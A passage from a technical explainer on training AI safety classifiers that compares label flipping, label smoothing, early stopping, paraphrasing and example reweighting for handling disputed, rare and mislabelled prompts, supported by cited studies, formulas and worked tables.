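*Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) gives the general version, with a separate flip rate for each class, and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves the same linear relation for a family of other training objectives. At a flip rate of 5%:

| True unsafe rate (η) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
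|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal score after flipping | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Symmetric flips don't change the ideal score of a fully ambiguous input (η = 0.5), whatever the flip rate ε. For such an input, they only limit how confidently the classifier can fit the single label it happens to have. The ideal scores of clearer inputs shift towards 0.5, but they stay in the same order as long as ε is below 0.5, and developers can correct the shift after training.

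### Confident or borderline examples

DisturbLabel flips labels at the same rate for every example, though most are easy and don't need it. In *Disturbing Target Values for Neural Network Regularization*, Kim, Lukashonak and colleagues (2021) argued that overfitting comes from labels the model is already confident about. Their Directional DisturbLabel flips only those labels, allowing a flip if the cosine similarity between the label and the model's predicted probabilities is at least 0.5.

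They tested it on six image datasets with five runs each. Without dropout, it had a lower average error than DisturbLabel on three datasets with LeNet and on four with ResNet18, a deeper network. The clearest gains were with LeNet, where the error fell from 23.8% to 22.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.8% to 56.4% on CIFAR-100. Most other differences were within the variation between runs, and dropout alone matched the CIFAR-10 result. Kim and colleagues tuned α separately for each dataset, choosing values from 5% to 50%.

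Their confidence rule doesn't carry over well to two classes. If the classifier gives the example's label a probability q, the condition is

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}} \ge 0.5,$$

which holds whenever q is at least 0.37. A prompt that the classifier narrowly gets wrong would count as confident. A safety classifier would need a stricter cut-off, such as q ≥ 0.8.

The opposite rule, flipping only borderline examples, can't prevent memorisation if it uses the classifier's current score, although it sounds like a better match for the email prompt. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes rules of both kinds from earlier research. Some smooth confident predictions more, and others smooth examples near the decision boundary more. The table shows the average gradient for a prompt labelled "unsafe" at a flip rate of 5%. The confident rule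 flips labels at scores of 0.8 and above, and the borderline rule flips them at scores between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Current score | No flips | Flip all | Flip confident | Flip borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Score settles at | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

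Under the borderline rule, flips slightly slow the score as it moves through the middle range, then stop just as the classifier starts to memorise the label. The confident rule has the same end point as flipping everything but doesn't interfere earlier. It also helps with rare examples like the ram question, because the classifier can learn the correct label before any flips begin.

A developer who wants to flip only disputed prompts should therefore choose them in advance, using annotators' disagreements or an earlier training run, and keep them eligible for flipping throughout training. Where several annotators have voted, their share of "unsafe" votes is a better training target than any flip rate, because it shows which label most of them chose and by what margin.

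Yang and colleagues avoid choosing a rule by training with a variational method, which learns a distribution over the model's parameters instead of a single setting. They show that this is equivalent to adding a different amount of label noise to each example, with the most going to atypical and ambiguous ones. On image datasets with wrong labels, this beat standard label smoothing, by up to 9% in accuracy for one kind of error. Adding more noise to atypical examples is a concern for safety data, because the ram question and the email prompt are both atypical.

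### What the random draws add

Fresh flips and smoothing have the same average gradient, but the individual gradients differ. For a prompt labelled "unsafe" whose prediction has settled at 0.95, the gradient with smoothing is exactly zero. With 5% flips, it is −0.05 on most passes and +0.95 on one pass in twenty. These gradients average to zero but have a variance of ε(1 − ε), or 0.0475, so the flips keep moving the parameters at a point where smoothing would not.

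Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, analysed this disturbance for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm. Many parameter settings can fit the training data equally well. The noise moves the model towards flat ones, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and these often do better on new data. The strength of the effect depends on

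$$\lambda = \frac{\text{learning rate} \times \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\text{batch size}}.$$

Doubling the batch size therefore halves λ, but the average effect of the flips doesn't depend on batch size. Momentum, a common addition to SGD that carries part of each update over to the next, multiplies λ by ten at its usual setting of 0.9.

Damian and colleagues also started a ResNet18 from deliberately bad solutions. One fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly but got only 48% of the test images right, because the network had first memorised random labels. Plain SGD can't move away from such a solution, since a perfect fit leaves no gradient. With fresh label flips at a rate of 20%, training did move the network away, and its accuracy came within one percentage point of a normally trained network's.

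*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory for classification that addresses memorisation more directly. In its model, each input has a signal, which its whole class shares, and noise, which is unique to that input. The classifier learns the signal from every example, so a few flips in each step hardly affect that learning. It can learn an input's noise only from that one example, and each flip of its label undoes some of the memorisation. Huang and colleagues prove that memorisation stays bounded while the learned signal keeps growing.

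Both results compare flips with plain training, so neither shows how much smoothing alone would achieve. Huang and colleagues stress that smoothing and flips are equivalent only in expectation, and that training can proceed differently. Xie and colleagues compared the two directly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Soft labels with the same averages as the flipped labels did about as well as ordinary labels, while flips clearly reduced the error. This is evidence that the randomness itself helps, but it comes from one small network, and *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* cites research in which smoothing gave consistent gains across many tasks.

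The theory also doesn't closely match how developers train guard models. Huang and colleagues' proof covers a two-layer network trained on all its data at every step. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant, and *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) shows that fresh label noise makes Adam favour a different kind of flatness from the one SGD favours. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), label noise that was stronger in some directions than in others led to sharper solutions. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) leaves extending its theory to classification as an open problem.

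Fine-tuning often lasts only a few epochs, too few for the expected loss to describe well what happens to any one prompt. Over three epochs at a flip rate of 5%, 86% of examples never have their label flipped, and 0.7% have the wrong label in at least two epochs. Smoothing gives every example the intended target on every pass, so it is safer for short training runs.

### Fixed flips become label errors

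With fixed flips, an example has the same label in every epoch, so its labels never average out. At a flip rate of 5%, the email prompt has a 95% chance of keeping its original label, and then nothing limits its score. Otherwise, the classifier sees the opposite label every time and memorises it. Fixed flips resemble smoothing only across groups of similar prompts, and only while the classifier can't tell the prompts apart.

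In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured how much a small network's predictions revealed about the wrong labels in its MNIST training data. The amount rose as the network memorised those labels, but stayed near zero for test images with newly drawn wrong labels. Liu, Razavian and colleagues saw their image network memorise wrong labels only late in training, and *Reason to Rote* (2025) found the same pattern in language models trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers.

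Stopping early may not make fixed flips harmless, because models don't always learn the right labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports arithmetic experiments in which models learned the wrong labels faster than the right ones in the first epochs. This is probably because each wrong label can influence the model more than each right one when every update uses the whole dataset.

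Short fine-tuning runs do tolerate some fixed flips. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a text classifier with about 395 million parameters for four epochs on 2,818 examples. It picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They replaced some training labels and tested on unaltered ones:

| Replaced labels | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
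|---|---|
| 10%, random option | −0.2 |
| 20%, random option | −3.4 |
| 40%, random option | −8.7 |
| 20%, the option most easily confused with the right one | −7.4 |

The first result is within the margin of error, which runs from −1.7 to +1.4. At 20%, confusable labels did more than twice as much damage as random ones, although each figure comes from a single run. Part of the reason may be that all the wrong labels for a given option pointed to the same alternative, which makes them look like a pattern. The same is true of every flip in a safe/unsafe classifier. If a developer flips many similar borderline prompts, the classifier may learn a different policy for that topic.

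*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested much higher flip rates on reviews labeled positive or negative. With 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.7% for GPT-2, from 94.4% to 90.7% for Qwen2 and from 94.1% to 91.6% for Llama-2. With 40% flipped, Qwen2 fell to 57.7%, not much better than guessing. Llama-2 reached 95.1% with 30% flipped, but it scored below the clean baseline at both 20% and 40%, so the gain was probably chance. Fixed flips are useful as probes for finding label errors, but these results give little reason to train a final model on labels flipped this way.

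### Flips in one direction

Suppose a developer turns 5% of "unsafe" labels into "safe" and leaves the "safe" labels alone. An input with a true unsafe rate of η then has an ideal score of 0.95η. That score reaches a threshold of 0.5 only when

$$\eta = \frac{0.5}{0.95} \approx 0.526.$$

An input that 52% of annotators would call unsafe now passes. One-sided flips make the policy slightly more permissive, even for a classifier that learns its data perfectly. Flipping 5% of "safe" labels instead moves the boundary the other way, to 0.474. With flip rates $\varepsilon_s$ for safe and $\varepsilon_u$ for unsafe examples, a threshold t corresponds to

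$$\eta = \frac{t-\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_s-\varepsilon_u}.$$

Symmetric flips change what every threshold except 0.5 means. When 5% of labels are flipped, a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a true unsafe rate of 0.944, and an ideal classifier's score never reaches 0.97. Guards with a separate threshold for each category of harm, such as HaloGuard, would have to reset all of them.

In principle, developers would only have to choose a new threshold. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a study from gamma-ray astronomy, explains that if labels are flipped at random within each class, an ideal classifier trained on them has the same ROC curve (recall plotted against the false-positive rate at every threshold) as one trained on clean labels. If the flips depend on the text, as they do when a developer flips only disputed prompts, scores shift by different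 amounts for different inputs, and one new threshold can't correct them all.

### When unsafe examples are rare

The same flip rate does very different things to a common class and a rare one. Suppose a developer flips 2% of 100,000 labels symmetrically:

| | 2% unsafe | 20% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe examples | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Unsafe examples flipped to "safe" | 40 | 400 |
| Safe examples flipped to "unsafe" | 1,960 | 1,600 |
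| All examples now labelled "unsafe" | 3,920 | 21,200 |
| Share of "unsafe" labels that are false | 50% | 7.5% |

When 2% of the data is unsafe, flipping 2% of labels at random makes half of all "unsafe" labels false, but only 0.04% of "safe" labels. An ideal classifier could still tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, because the false labels are spread over 98,000 safe prompts and raise their scores only to 0.02. The task is harder for a real classifier, which has to learn a rare harm from perhaps twenty examples in a class where half the labels are false. Class weights make the problem worse. If the developer multiplies the loss on "unsafe" labels by 49 to balance the classes, the ideal score of a plainly safe prompt rises from 0.02 to 0.5.

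The practical rule is to set the flip rate separately for each class, so that about as many labels change in one direction as in the other. If a share π of the data is unsafe, this means

$$\varepsilon_s = \varepsilon_u\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If 2% of the data is unsafe and 2% of unsafe examples are flipped, flipping 0.04% of safe examples changes about the same number of labels in each direction. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, that is about 40 each way. About 2% of the resulting "unsafe" labels are then false, whereas half would be false if both classes were flipped at 2%. The unequal rates barely move the decision boundary, since a threshold of 0.5 on the flipped labels corresponds to a probability of 0.51 under the original labels. But a flip rate of 0.04% does almost nothing to stop the classifier from memorising disputed prompts that happen to be labelled "safe".

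Flipping only prompts whose labels are disputed largely avoids this problem, because the two labels are usually more balanced among those prompts. If the same dataset contains 1,000 such prompts, 400 of them labelled "unsafe", symmetric flips at 5% change about 20 labels from "unsafe" to "safe" and 30 from "safe" to "unsafe". Flipped labels then make up only 1.5% of the "unsafe" class.

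## Whether flipped labels reduce memorisation or improve robustness

No published study appears to have tested deliberate label flips in a safety classifier. Developers who identify borderline examples tend to train on them more instead. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), for example, researchers sampled four outputs from a guard model for each prompt in WildGuard's training set. The model classified 85% of the prompts correctly all four times, and the researchers added extra copies of prompts it got right only two or three times.

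The evidence for flipping is therefore indirect. Experiments on guard models show that the models memorise hard examples, and measure how much F1 they lose when some of their labels are wrong. The tests of fresh flips used image classifiers, which may respond differently from guard models.

### Guards do memorise hard examples

A classifier that has memorised an example is more confident about it than about similar examples it has never seen. An outsider can sometimes use this difference to work out whether a particular conversation was in the training data, which is a serious privacy problem if the conversation was about self-harm. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*. Membership inference attacks usually target examples that a model classifies with high confidence, but Hughes and colleagues expected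 ambiguous examples to reveal more. General patterns don't determine the label of an ambiguous example, so a classifier that is confident about the label has probably memorised the example.

The researchers fine-tuned classifiers from four language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The five datasets included toxic prompts, attempts to get round safeguards, ordinary chats and conversations with people in distress. For one classifier, which detected users who might need emotional support, the researchers could identify 19% of the distress conversations in its training data while wrongly identifying 5% of those that were not in it. Existing methods, which don't focus on hard examples, identified about 3.5 times fewer, hardly more than the 5% that guessing would identify. The 19% is presumably a share of the hardest conversations, since the researchers' method considers only those. The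 method requires a copy of the conversation to check and does not reconstruct any text.

In all four models, memorisation was easiest to detect in the tenth of examples with the lowest confidence and close to undetectable in the tenth with the highest. Detectability also varied by topic. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection scores were between 0.66 and 0.73 for the "controversial topics" category of BeaverTails. For clearer categories such as financial crime and drug abuse, one model's scores were as low as 0.55.

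This is good evidence that guards memorise hard examples, but not all of these examples are disputed. Hughes and colleagues counted an example as hard if a separate classifier gave its label a low probability. If that probability is 0.05, the example is far from the decision boundary, and its label may be wrong, like the label on the yeast question. The study also measured a threat to privacy, so it doesn't show whether memorisation makes a guard worse at judging new prompts.

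### What label noise costs a guard

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested how well guards cope with wrong labels. The main model, LeanGuard, has 395 million parameters and outputs labels directly. Na trained it on GuardReasoner's 127,000 examples after corrupting a random share of the labels, and did the same with T5, a smaller model that writes its verdict as text. These are the F1 scores, averaged over harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals:

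| Labels corrupted | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average change per 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 83.04 | 82.16 | 81.54 | 80.56 | −0.81 |
| T5 | 80.02 | 78.68 | 76.99 | 75.43 | −1.55 |

LeanGuard tolerates random label errors well. With 10% of its training labels corrupted, it still matches the smallest GuardReasoner model, which was trained on the original labels and scored 82.05. T5's score fell almost twice as much as LeanGuard's, but size may not be the reason, because the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining.

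F1 fell at every step in the table, so the classifier tolerated the corrupted labels but did not benefit from them. The small size of the fall is to be expected, because symmetric noise does not move the boundary at 0.5, and an ideal classifier would give the same verdicts. At 30% noise, its scores would shrink to the range between 0.3 and 0.7, but F1 at a fixed threshold can't show this.

The experiment also provides little evidence about flip rates of 1 or 2%. If F1 falls in proportion to the flip rate, flipping 2% of labels would lower LeanGuard's F1 by about 0.16 points. The standard deviation between training runs is 0.26 points, so a change of 0.16 points in either direction would be hard to detect. Training lasted only one epoch, so the model saw each example once, with one label. This meant there was no difference between fresh and fixed flips, and the model had little opportunity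 to memorise anything.

Real label errors probably do more damage than random ones. In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) studied images of which crowd workers had mislabelled about 17–18%. Networks trained on these labels were up to 6% less accurate than networks trained on random flips that confused the same classes in the same proportions. To find out why, they trained 1,500 networks, leaving out a different part of the data each time. For many of the human errors, a network predicted the wrong label even when it had not trained on that image. For example, workers had labelled a group of similar-looking deer as horses, so a network could learn the mistake from the rest of the group.

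With 35% of labels wrong in both cases, accuracy was 4.5 to 9 points lower when Lim and colleagues flipped labels in tight clusters of similar images than when they flipped them along the decision boundary. The flips were fixed and the rate was very high, but the result suggests that a developer should avoid concentrating deliberate flips on one topic.

### The case for fresh flips

In theory, fresh label flips lead to flatter solutions and less memorisation, but neither result shows that a guard would benefit. When Damian and colleagues used them to improve networks with bad starting points, the networks at best matched ordinary training with small batches, which developers already use.

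Huang and colleagues prove a much larger benefit. In their setting, plain training fits the data almost perfectly but misclassifies at least 24% of new examples, while training with flips brings that error close to zero. However, the proof assumes that the pattern shared by examples in each class is weak compared with the noise in individual examples. In their tests on photos, the advantage of flips grew as they added noise to the images. The proof also requires a minimum flip rate, which gets smaller as the training set grows.

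Most safety data doesn't look like this. Na found that a single linear direction in LeanGuard's internal representation separates harmful from harmless inputs with an AUC of 0.926, so the shared pattern is strong. Flipping labels might still help with the more ambiguous inputs, but the theory gives no reason to expect a large gain across the whole dataset.

The best experimental evidence for flips comes from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to fool it. Its robustness to such attacks often peaks during training and then declines. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NoiLIn*, added fresh flips, starting at 5% of labels and raising the rate whenever robustness fell on a validation set. They compared this with label smoothing. The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10:

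| Method | Attacked images, best epoch | Attacked images, last epoch | Ordinary images, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 48.09 | 43.30 | 84.76 |
| With fixed label smoothing | 48.60 | 43.44 | 85.15 |
| With smoothing that increased like the flips | 48.68 | 45.23 | 85.20 |
| With fresh flips | 48.74 | 47.93 | 83.86 |

Flipping labels prevented most of the decline, but smoothing them did not, even on the same schedule. This suggests that the random variation between epochs matters, not just the average label. However, the advantage nearly disappears if the developer keeps the best epoch instead of the last. Adversarial training alone then reaches 48.09% on attacked images, slightly more than the final network trained with flips. It scores 1.9 points lower on ordinary images, so flips retain a modest advantage.

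Developers could not use this method to train a safety classifier. Zhang and colleagues allowed the flip rate to rise as high as 60%, and they argue that adversarial training needs rates of 40% or more. The correct label can still be the most common one at those rates when there are ten classes, but with two classes, flipping more than half the labels teaches the classifier the opposite of what the developer wants. The attacks in the experiment also make tiny changes to pixels, whereas people who try to get past a guard reword or encode a request. The experiment shows that flips can improve robustness in some settings, but it does not support a flip rate of 1 or 2% in a guard.

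### Why rare harms may need memorisation

Feldman makes the main argument against suppressing memorisation. Many datasets contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones, and the training set may include only one example of each rare kind. Nothing else in the data indicates that example's label, so a model can learn it only by memorising it. The training data also doesn't show whether more inputs of that kind will appear later. If they do, a model that memorised none of these examples will tend to misclassify them.

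Rare kinds of prompt can together have a large effect on accuracy, even if each has little effect alone. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 training prompts are each the only example of its kind, and each kind makes up one in 100,000 future prompts. A classifier that learns nothing from these examples could get up to 3% of future prompts wrong.

Rare harms fit this description. An invented example is the prompt "What could I slip into my neighbour's hives so the bees don't last the winter?" in a training set where no other example involves bees. The theory of Huang and colleagues treats whatever is unique to one example as noise, and here that includes what makes the prompt harmful. A guard built on a pretrained language model may connect the prompt with other kinds of sabotage, so fewer harms are isolated for it than for a model trained from scratch. New slang for a drug would be harder, because pretraining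 might not have covered it.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a network cannot memorise. They gave every training image a second, random label and added a small output layer to predict it. A random label is unrelated to an image's content, so the layer can predict it only if the network's internal representation identifies individual images. When the network was trained normally on ImageNet, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels. The researchers then added a penalty that discouraged the network from keeping information that identifies individual images.

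On ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy on new images by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images per class, it lowered accuracy. It also didn't help on a small part of ImageNet, although the network memorised more of this smaller dataset. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, the penalty stopped the network from learning classes with fewer than 80 training images. It also didn't improve performance on a text task, sorting Yahoo! Answers questions by topic.

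These results support the long-tail argument, but on CIFAR-100 there was almost no correlation (0.08) between how well the extra layer predicted an image's random label and Feldman's memorisation score for that image. Becker and colleagues argue that Feldman's score measures how unusual an example is within its dataset, while theirs measures memorisation whether or not it is useful. A technique could therefore reduce one kind of memorisation without affecting the other.

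A low rate of fresh flips also has a much weaker effect than their penalty. At a flip rate of 5%, the score for the beehive prompt can still reach 0.95, so the classifier learns the label. The bigger risk is that, by chance, the classifier sees a rare harm only or mostly with the wrong label. If a dataset contains 500 harms with one example each and the developer flips 2% of labels, about ten of these harms would have only the wrong label in one epoch of training. Fixed flips would have the same effect however long training lasted. With fresh flips over three epochs, each example has only about a 0.1% chance of having the wrong label in at least two of them, so probably none or one of the 500 would be affected. A developer can avoid this risk by not flipping labels in categories of harm that have few examples.

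### Other ways to limit memorisation

Label smoothing has the same average effect as flipping labels, without the risk of training on a wrong label. Na tried it on LeanGuard, and the average F1 was 82.88 with smoothing and 82.90 without. This is the closest available evidence on how flips would affect a guard's accuracy, and it shows no effect. Smoothing may still be worth using for its effect on scores.

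**Early stopping**, which ends training before the model has memorised its wrong labels, works best for small models. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on data in which a fifth of the images showed cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at recognising cats and dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper networks did best after they had fitted every random label, so stopping earlier would not have helped them. The pattern was similar when the random labels were on images of cats and dogs instead.

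This weakens the argument for flips too, because it shows that a large network can memorise wrong labels without losing accuracy on new images. Na also found that longer training raised LeanGuard's average F1 from 82.90 to 83.37. Memorisation could still distort the scores of similar prompts or expose private conversations, and neither problem shows up in F1.

**More annotators** help most with disputed prompts. The ideal training target is the true unsafe rate, η, and the table compares how far different targets are from it, using the average squared distance:

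| True unsafe rate (η) | One label | One label with 5% flips or smoothing | Average of three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 |

For an evenly disputed prompt, adding labels from two more annotators and averaging all three reduces the error by two thirds, while a flip rate of 5% reduces it by about a fifth. A flip rate of 2% still leaves an error of 0.23. Averaging three labels for each of 1,000 disputed prompts would require 2,000 extra labels.

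As a cheaper substitute for extra annotators, Lim and colleagues combined each image's label with the labels of its 100 nearest neighbours. With 35% of labels wrong, this improved accuracy by 1.03 points when the errors were clustered, but only 0.19 points when they lay along the decision boundary. The method could also make labels worse for rare examples. The nearest neighbours of the ram question might be requests about hurting animals, which would shift its target towards "unsafe".

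**General regularisation**, such as weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, is another simple option. Becker and colleagues gave 10% of the ImageNet training images wrong labels. With their penalty, the network fitted fewer of the wrong labels, kept fitting the right ones, and became more accurate on new images. Label smoothing, dropout and weight decay improved accuracy by similar amounts, and strong weight decay almost eliminated the fitting of wrong labels. A developer who wants less memorisation can therefore start with weight decay, which most training software already includes. The extra layer is more useful for research because it shows where in a network memorisation happens. For example, when the researchers penalised memorisation in the last layer, it increased in some earlier layers.

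**Paraphrases** are the most promising option for private conversations. Hughes and colleagues compared two ways of enlarging a small dataset. Adding exact copies of the training examples made memorisation easier to detect, raising the average score for hard examples by 0.11 when the dataset doubled and by 0.14 when it quadrupled. Adding paraphrases written by another language model lowered the score by 0.08 and 0.10, and made the classifier more accurate than training on the original examples alone. Copying an example has much the same effect as giving it more weight, so developers who want a guard to learn more from a rare harm may do better to add paraphrases of the relevant examples.

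## How to weight persistent errors by type

Re-weighting suits correctly labeled examples that a classifier may keep getting wrong, such as the beehive prompt. A weight multiplies the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the logit, p − y. The developer has to decide how much extra weight to give a persistent error, and whether to give a missed harm more than a false alarm.

### Building the weight

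The starting point is a class weight. If 20,000 of 100,000 training prompts are unsafe, weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency makes an unsafe prompt count four times as much as a safe one. A milder option is to weight by the inverse square root of the frequency, which makes an unsafe prompt count twice as much. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) derives this choice from a simplified model of training and cites earlier experiments in which it worked well.

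The next factor, $1 + \beta m_i$, depends on how often the classifier gets example $i$ wrong. Here $m_i$ is the share of recent epochs in which the classifier misclassified the example or, if it reasons before giving a verdict, the share of wrong verdicts among several samples. The factor is 1 for an example the classifier always gets right and $1 + \beta$ for one it always gets wrong.

Persistent errors, here those with an $m_i$ of at least one half, also get an error-type weight $\lambda_i$. It equals $\lambda_{FN}$ for a missed harm, $\lambda_{FP}$ for a false alarm and 1 for every other example. A cap $u_{\max}$ then limits the product, and dividing by the average over all n examples keeps the mean weight at 1:

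$$u_i = \min\{\,u_{\max},\; c_{y_i}\,(1+\beta m_i)\,\lambda_i\,\}, \qquad w_i = \frac{u_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} u_j}.$$

The table uses class weights c of 1 for safe and 2 for unsafe, β = 1, $\lambda_{FN}$ = 3, $\lambda_{FP}$ = 1.5 and a cap of 8. The prompts are invented.

| Prompt | Label | Share of epochs wrong | Class × persistence × error type | After the cap | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
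| "How long should I boil an egg?" (easy) | safe | 0 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| The beehive prompt (persistent false negative) | unsafe | 1 | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 | 8 | 6.21 |
| "Can two poison frogs share a tank?" (persistent false positive) | safe | 1 | 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| "What should I tell Gran to get her bank PIN?" (occasional error) | unsafe | 0.25 | 2 × 1.25 × 1 = 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.94 |

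The final weights depend on the rest of the dataset. Here it has 78,000 easy safe prompts, 18,000 easy unsafe ones, 1,000 persistent errors of each type and 1,000 occasional errors in each class, so the average weight before normalising is 1.29. Without normalising, training would behave roughly as if the learning rate were 29% higher, at least with plain SGD. It is better to divide by the average of the whole dataset than by that of each mini-batch. With mini-batch averages, persistent false negatives would all get a weight of 1 in any mini-batch that contained nothing else.

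The cap limits the damage from label errors that reviewers missed. It reduces the 1,000 persistent false negatives' share of the total weight from 9% to 6.2%.

If the developer updates $m_i$ during training, an example loses its extra weight once the classifier has memorised it, even if the classifier still misjudges similar prompts. Computing $m_i$ from the predictions of a model that did not train on the example avoids this, and the weights can then stay fixed.

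### How error types differ from classes

Every false negative is an example labelled "unsafe", and every false positive is one labelled "safe", so weighting errors by type is class weighting restricted to the examples that the model gets wrong. Tripling the weight of all 20,000 unsafe prompts would mostly add weight to prompts that the classifier already handles well, whereas tripling it for only the 1,000 persistent false negatives leaves the other weights unchanged.

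Limiting the extra weight to one type of persistent error also concentrates it on label errors, which made up 74% of the apparent missed harms in an earlier example. A class weight would spread it across the whole class. Developers should therefore use error-type weights only for examples whose labels reviewers have confirmed.

### Focal loss and its opposite

Focal loss needs no record of past mistakes, because its weight depends only on the current score. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for finding objects in photos, where a detector checks about 100,000 locations per image and nearly all of them are background. Each background location has a small loss, but together they can swamp the few objects. If the model gives the example's label a probability q, the loss is

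$$\text{FL} = -(1-q)^{\gamma}\log q.$$

With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2. The factor $(1-q)^\gamma$ itself changes with the score, so the pull on the logit doesn't shrink by quite the same factor as the loss. Taking the derivative gives a pull of $(1-q)^{\gamma}\,(1 - q - \gamma q \log q)$:

| Probability of the label (q) | Factor on the loss, γ = 2 | Pull, cross-entropy | Pull, focal loss |
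|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

The last example's gradient is nine times as large as the first's with cross-entropy, and about 380 times as large with focal loss. In the first section, the 50 hard prompts and the 950 easy ones contributed equally to the total gradient. With focal loss, the hard prompts would contribute more than 99% of it. This helps if they are rare harms, but not if they are label errors. Robust losses reduce the influence of outliers, and Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as doing the opposite.

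Focal loss treats missed harms and false alarms alike unless the developer adds a class weight. Lin and colleagues added one, and it made their detector slightly more accurate.

*Constrained Instance and Class Reweighting for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (Kumar and Amid, 2021) takes the opposite approach and gives high-loss examples less weight, since their labels may be wrong. In one version, the weight is proportional to $e^{-L/\tau}$, where L is the cross-entropy loss and τ controls how quickly the weight falls as the loss rises. With τ = 1, the weight is proportional to q, the probability the classifier gives the label, so the pull is proportional to q(1 − q). A label with a probability of 0.05 then has the same pull as one with 0.95. This protects the classifier from the wrong label on the yeast question, but also makes the beehive prompt harder to learn.

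### Copies and learned weights

Oversampling is the simplest way to add weight. Repeating an example three times in each epoch has about the same effect as giving it a weight of 3. The copies usually fall in different mini-batches, which avoids a single very large update, but they make training longer. Paraphrases of the example are usually a better use of the extra time.

Other methods learn the weights. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, started from the conflict between the two approaches above. Wrong labels are a reason to favour examples with a low loss, while rare classes are a reason to favour those with a high loss. In a dataset with both problems, the loss alone can't show which policy is right. Their method therefore needs a small set of examples with clean labels, and repeats these steps for each mini-batch:

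1. Take a trial training step.
2. Work out, for each training example, whether slightly more weight would have lowered the loss on the clean examples.
3. Set its weight in proportion to that benefit, or to zero if more weight would have raised the loss.
4. Normalise the weights and take the real step.

Training takes about three times as long as usual. Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. When the wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes, accuracy was 68.0% with ordinary training and 86.9% with weights learned from 1,000 clean images. But random weights, which need no clean images, reached 86.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, which would explain most of the gain.

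The learned weights mattered more when all the wrong labels assigned examples to the same class, as they might in a safety dataset whose annotators marked anything doubtful as "unsafe". In that case, random weights reached 69.5%, while weights learned from ten clean images per class reached 86.7%. But ordinary training with early stopping, followed by fine-tuning on the same clean images, reached 85.2%.

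The method could also give too little weight to rare harms. An example gets weight when it pushes the model in the same direction as similar clean examples, so the beehive prompt would probably get little weight unless the clean set contained something like it.

*LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need a clean set and learns only three numbers, which control the weights of easy, moderate and hard examples. An example is easy if the model confidently predicts its label and hard if the model confidently predicts a different one. After each training batch, the method adjusts the three numbers using a validation batch, which may contain wrong labels. An example's weight is the sum of three terms, each at most 1, so no weight can exceed 3.

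On ten sets of medical images, LiLAW raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points with 50% added label noise, but by only 0.6 points with no added noise. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy by 1.35 points with 50% noise and didn't raise it without added noise. A safety dataset in which a few per cent of labels are wrong is closer to the case with no added noise, so the gain is likely to be small. LiLAW also doesn't distinguish missed harms from false alarms.

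### Boosting and wrong labels

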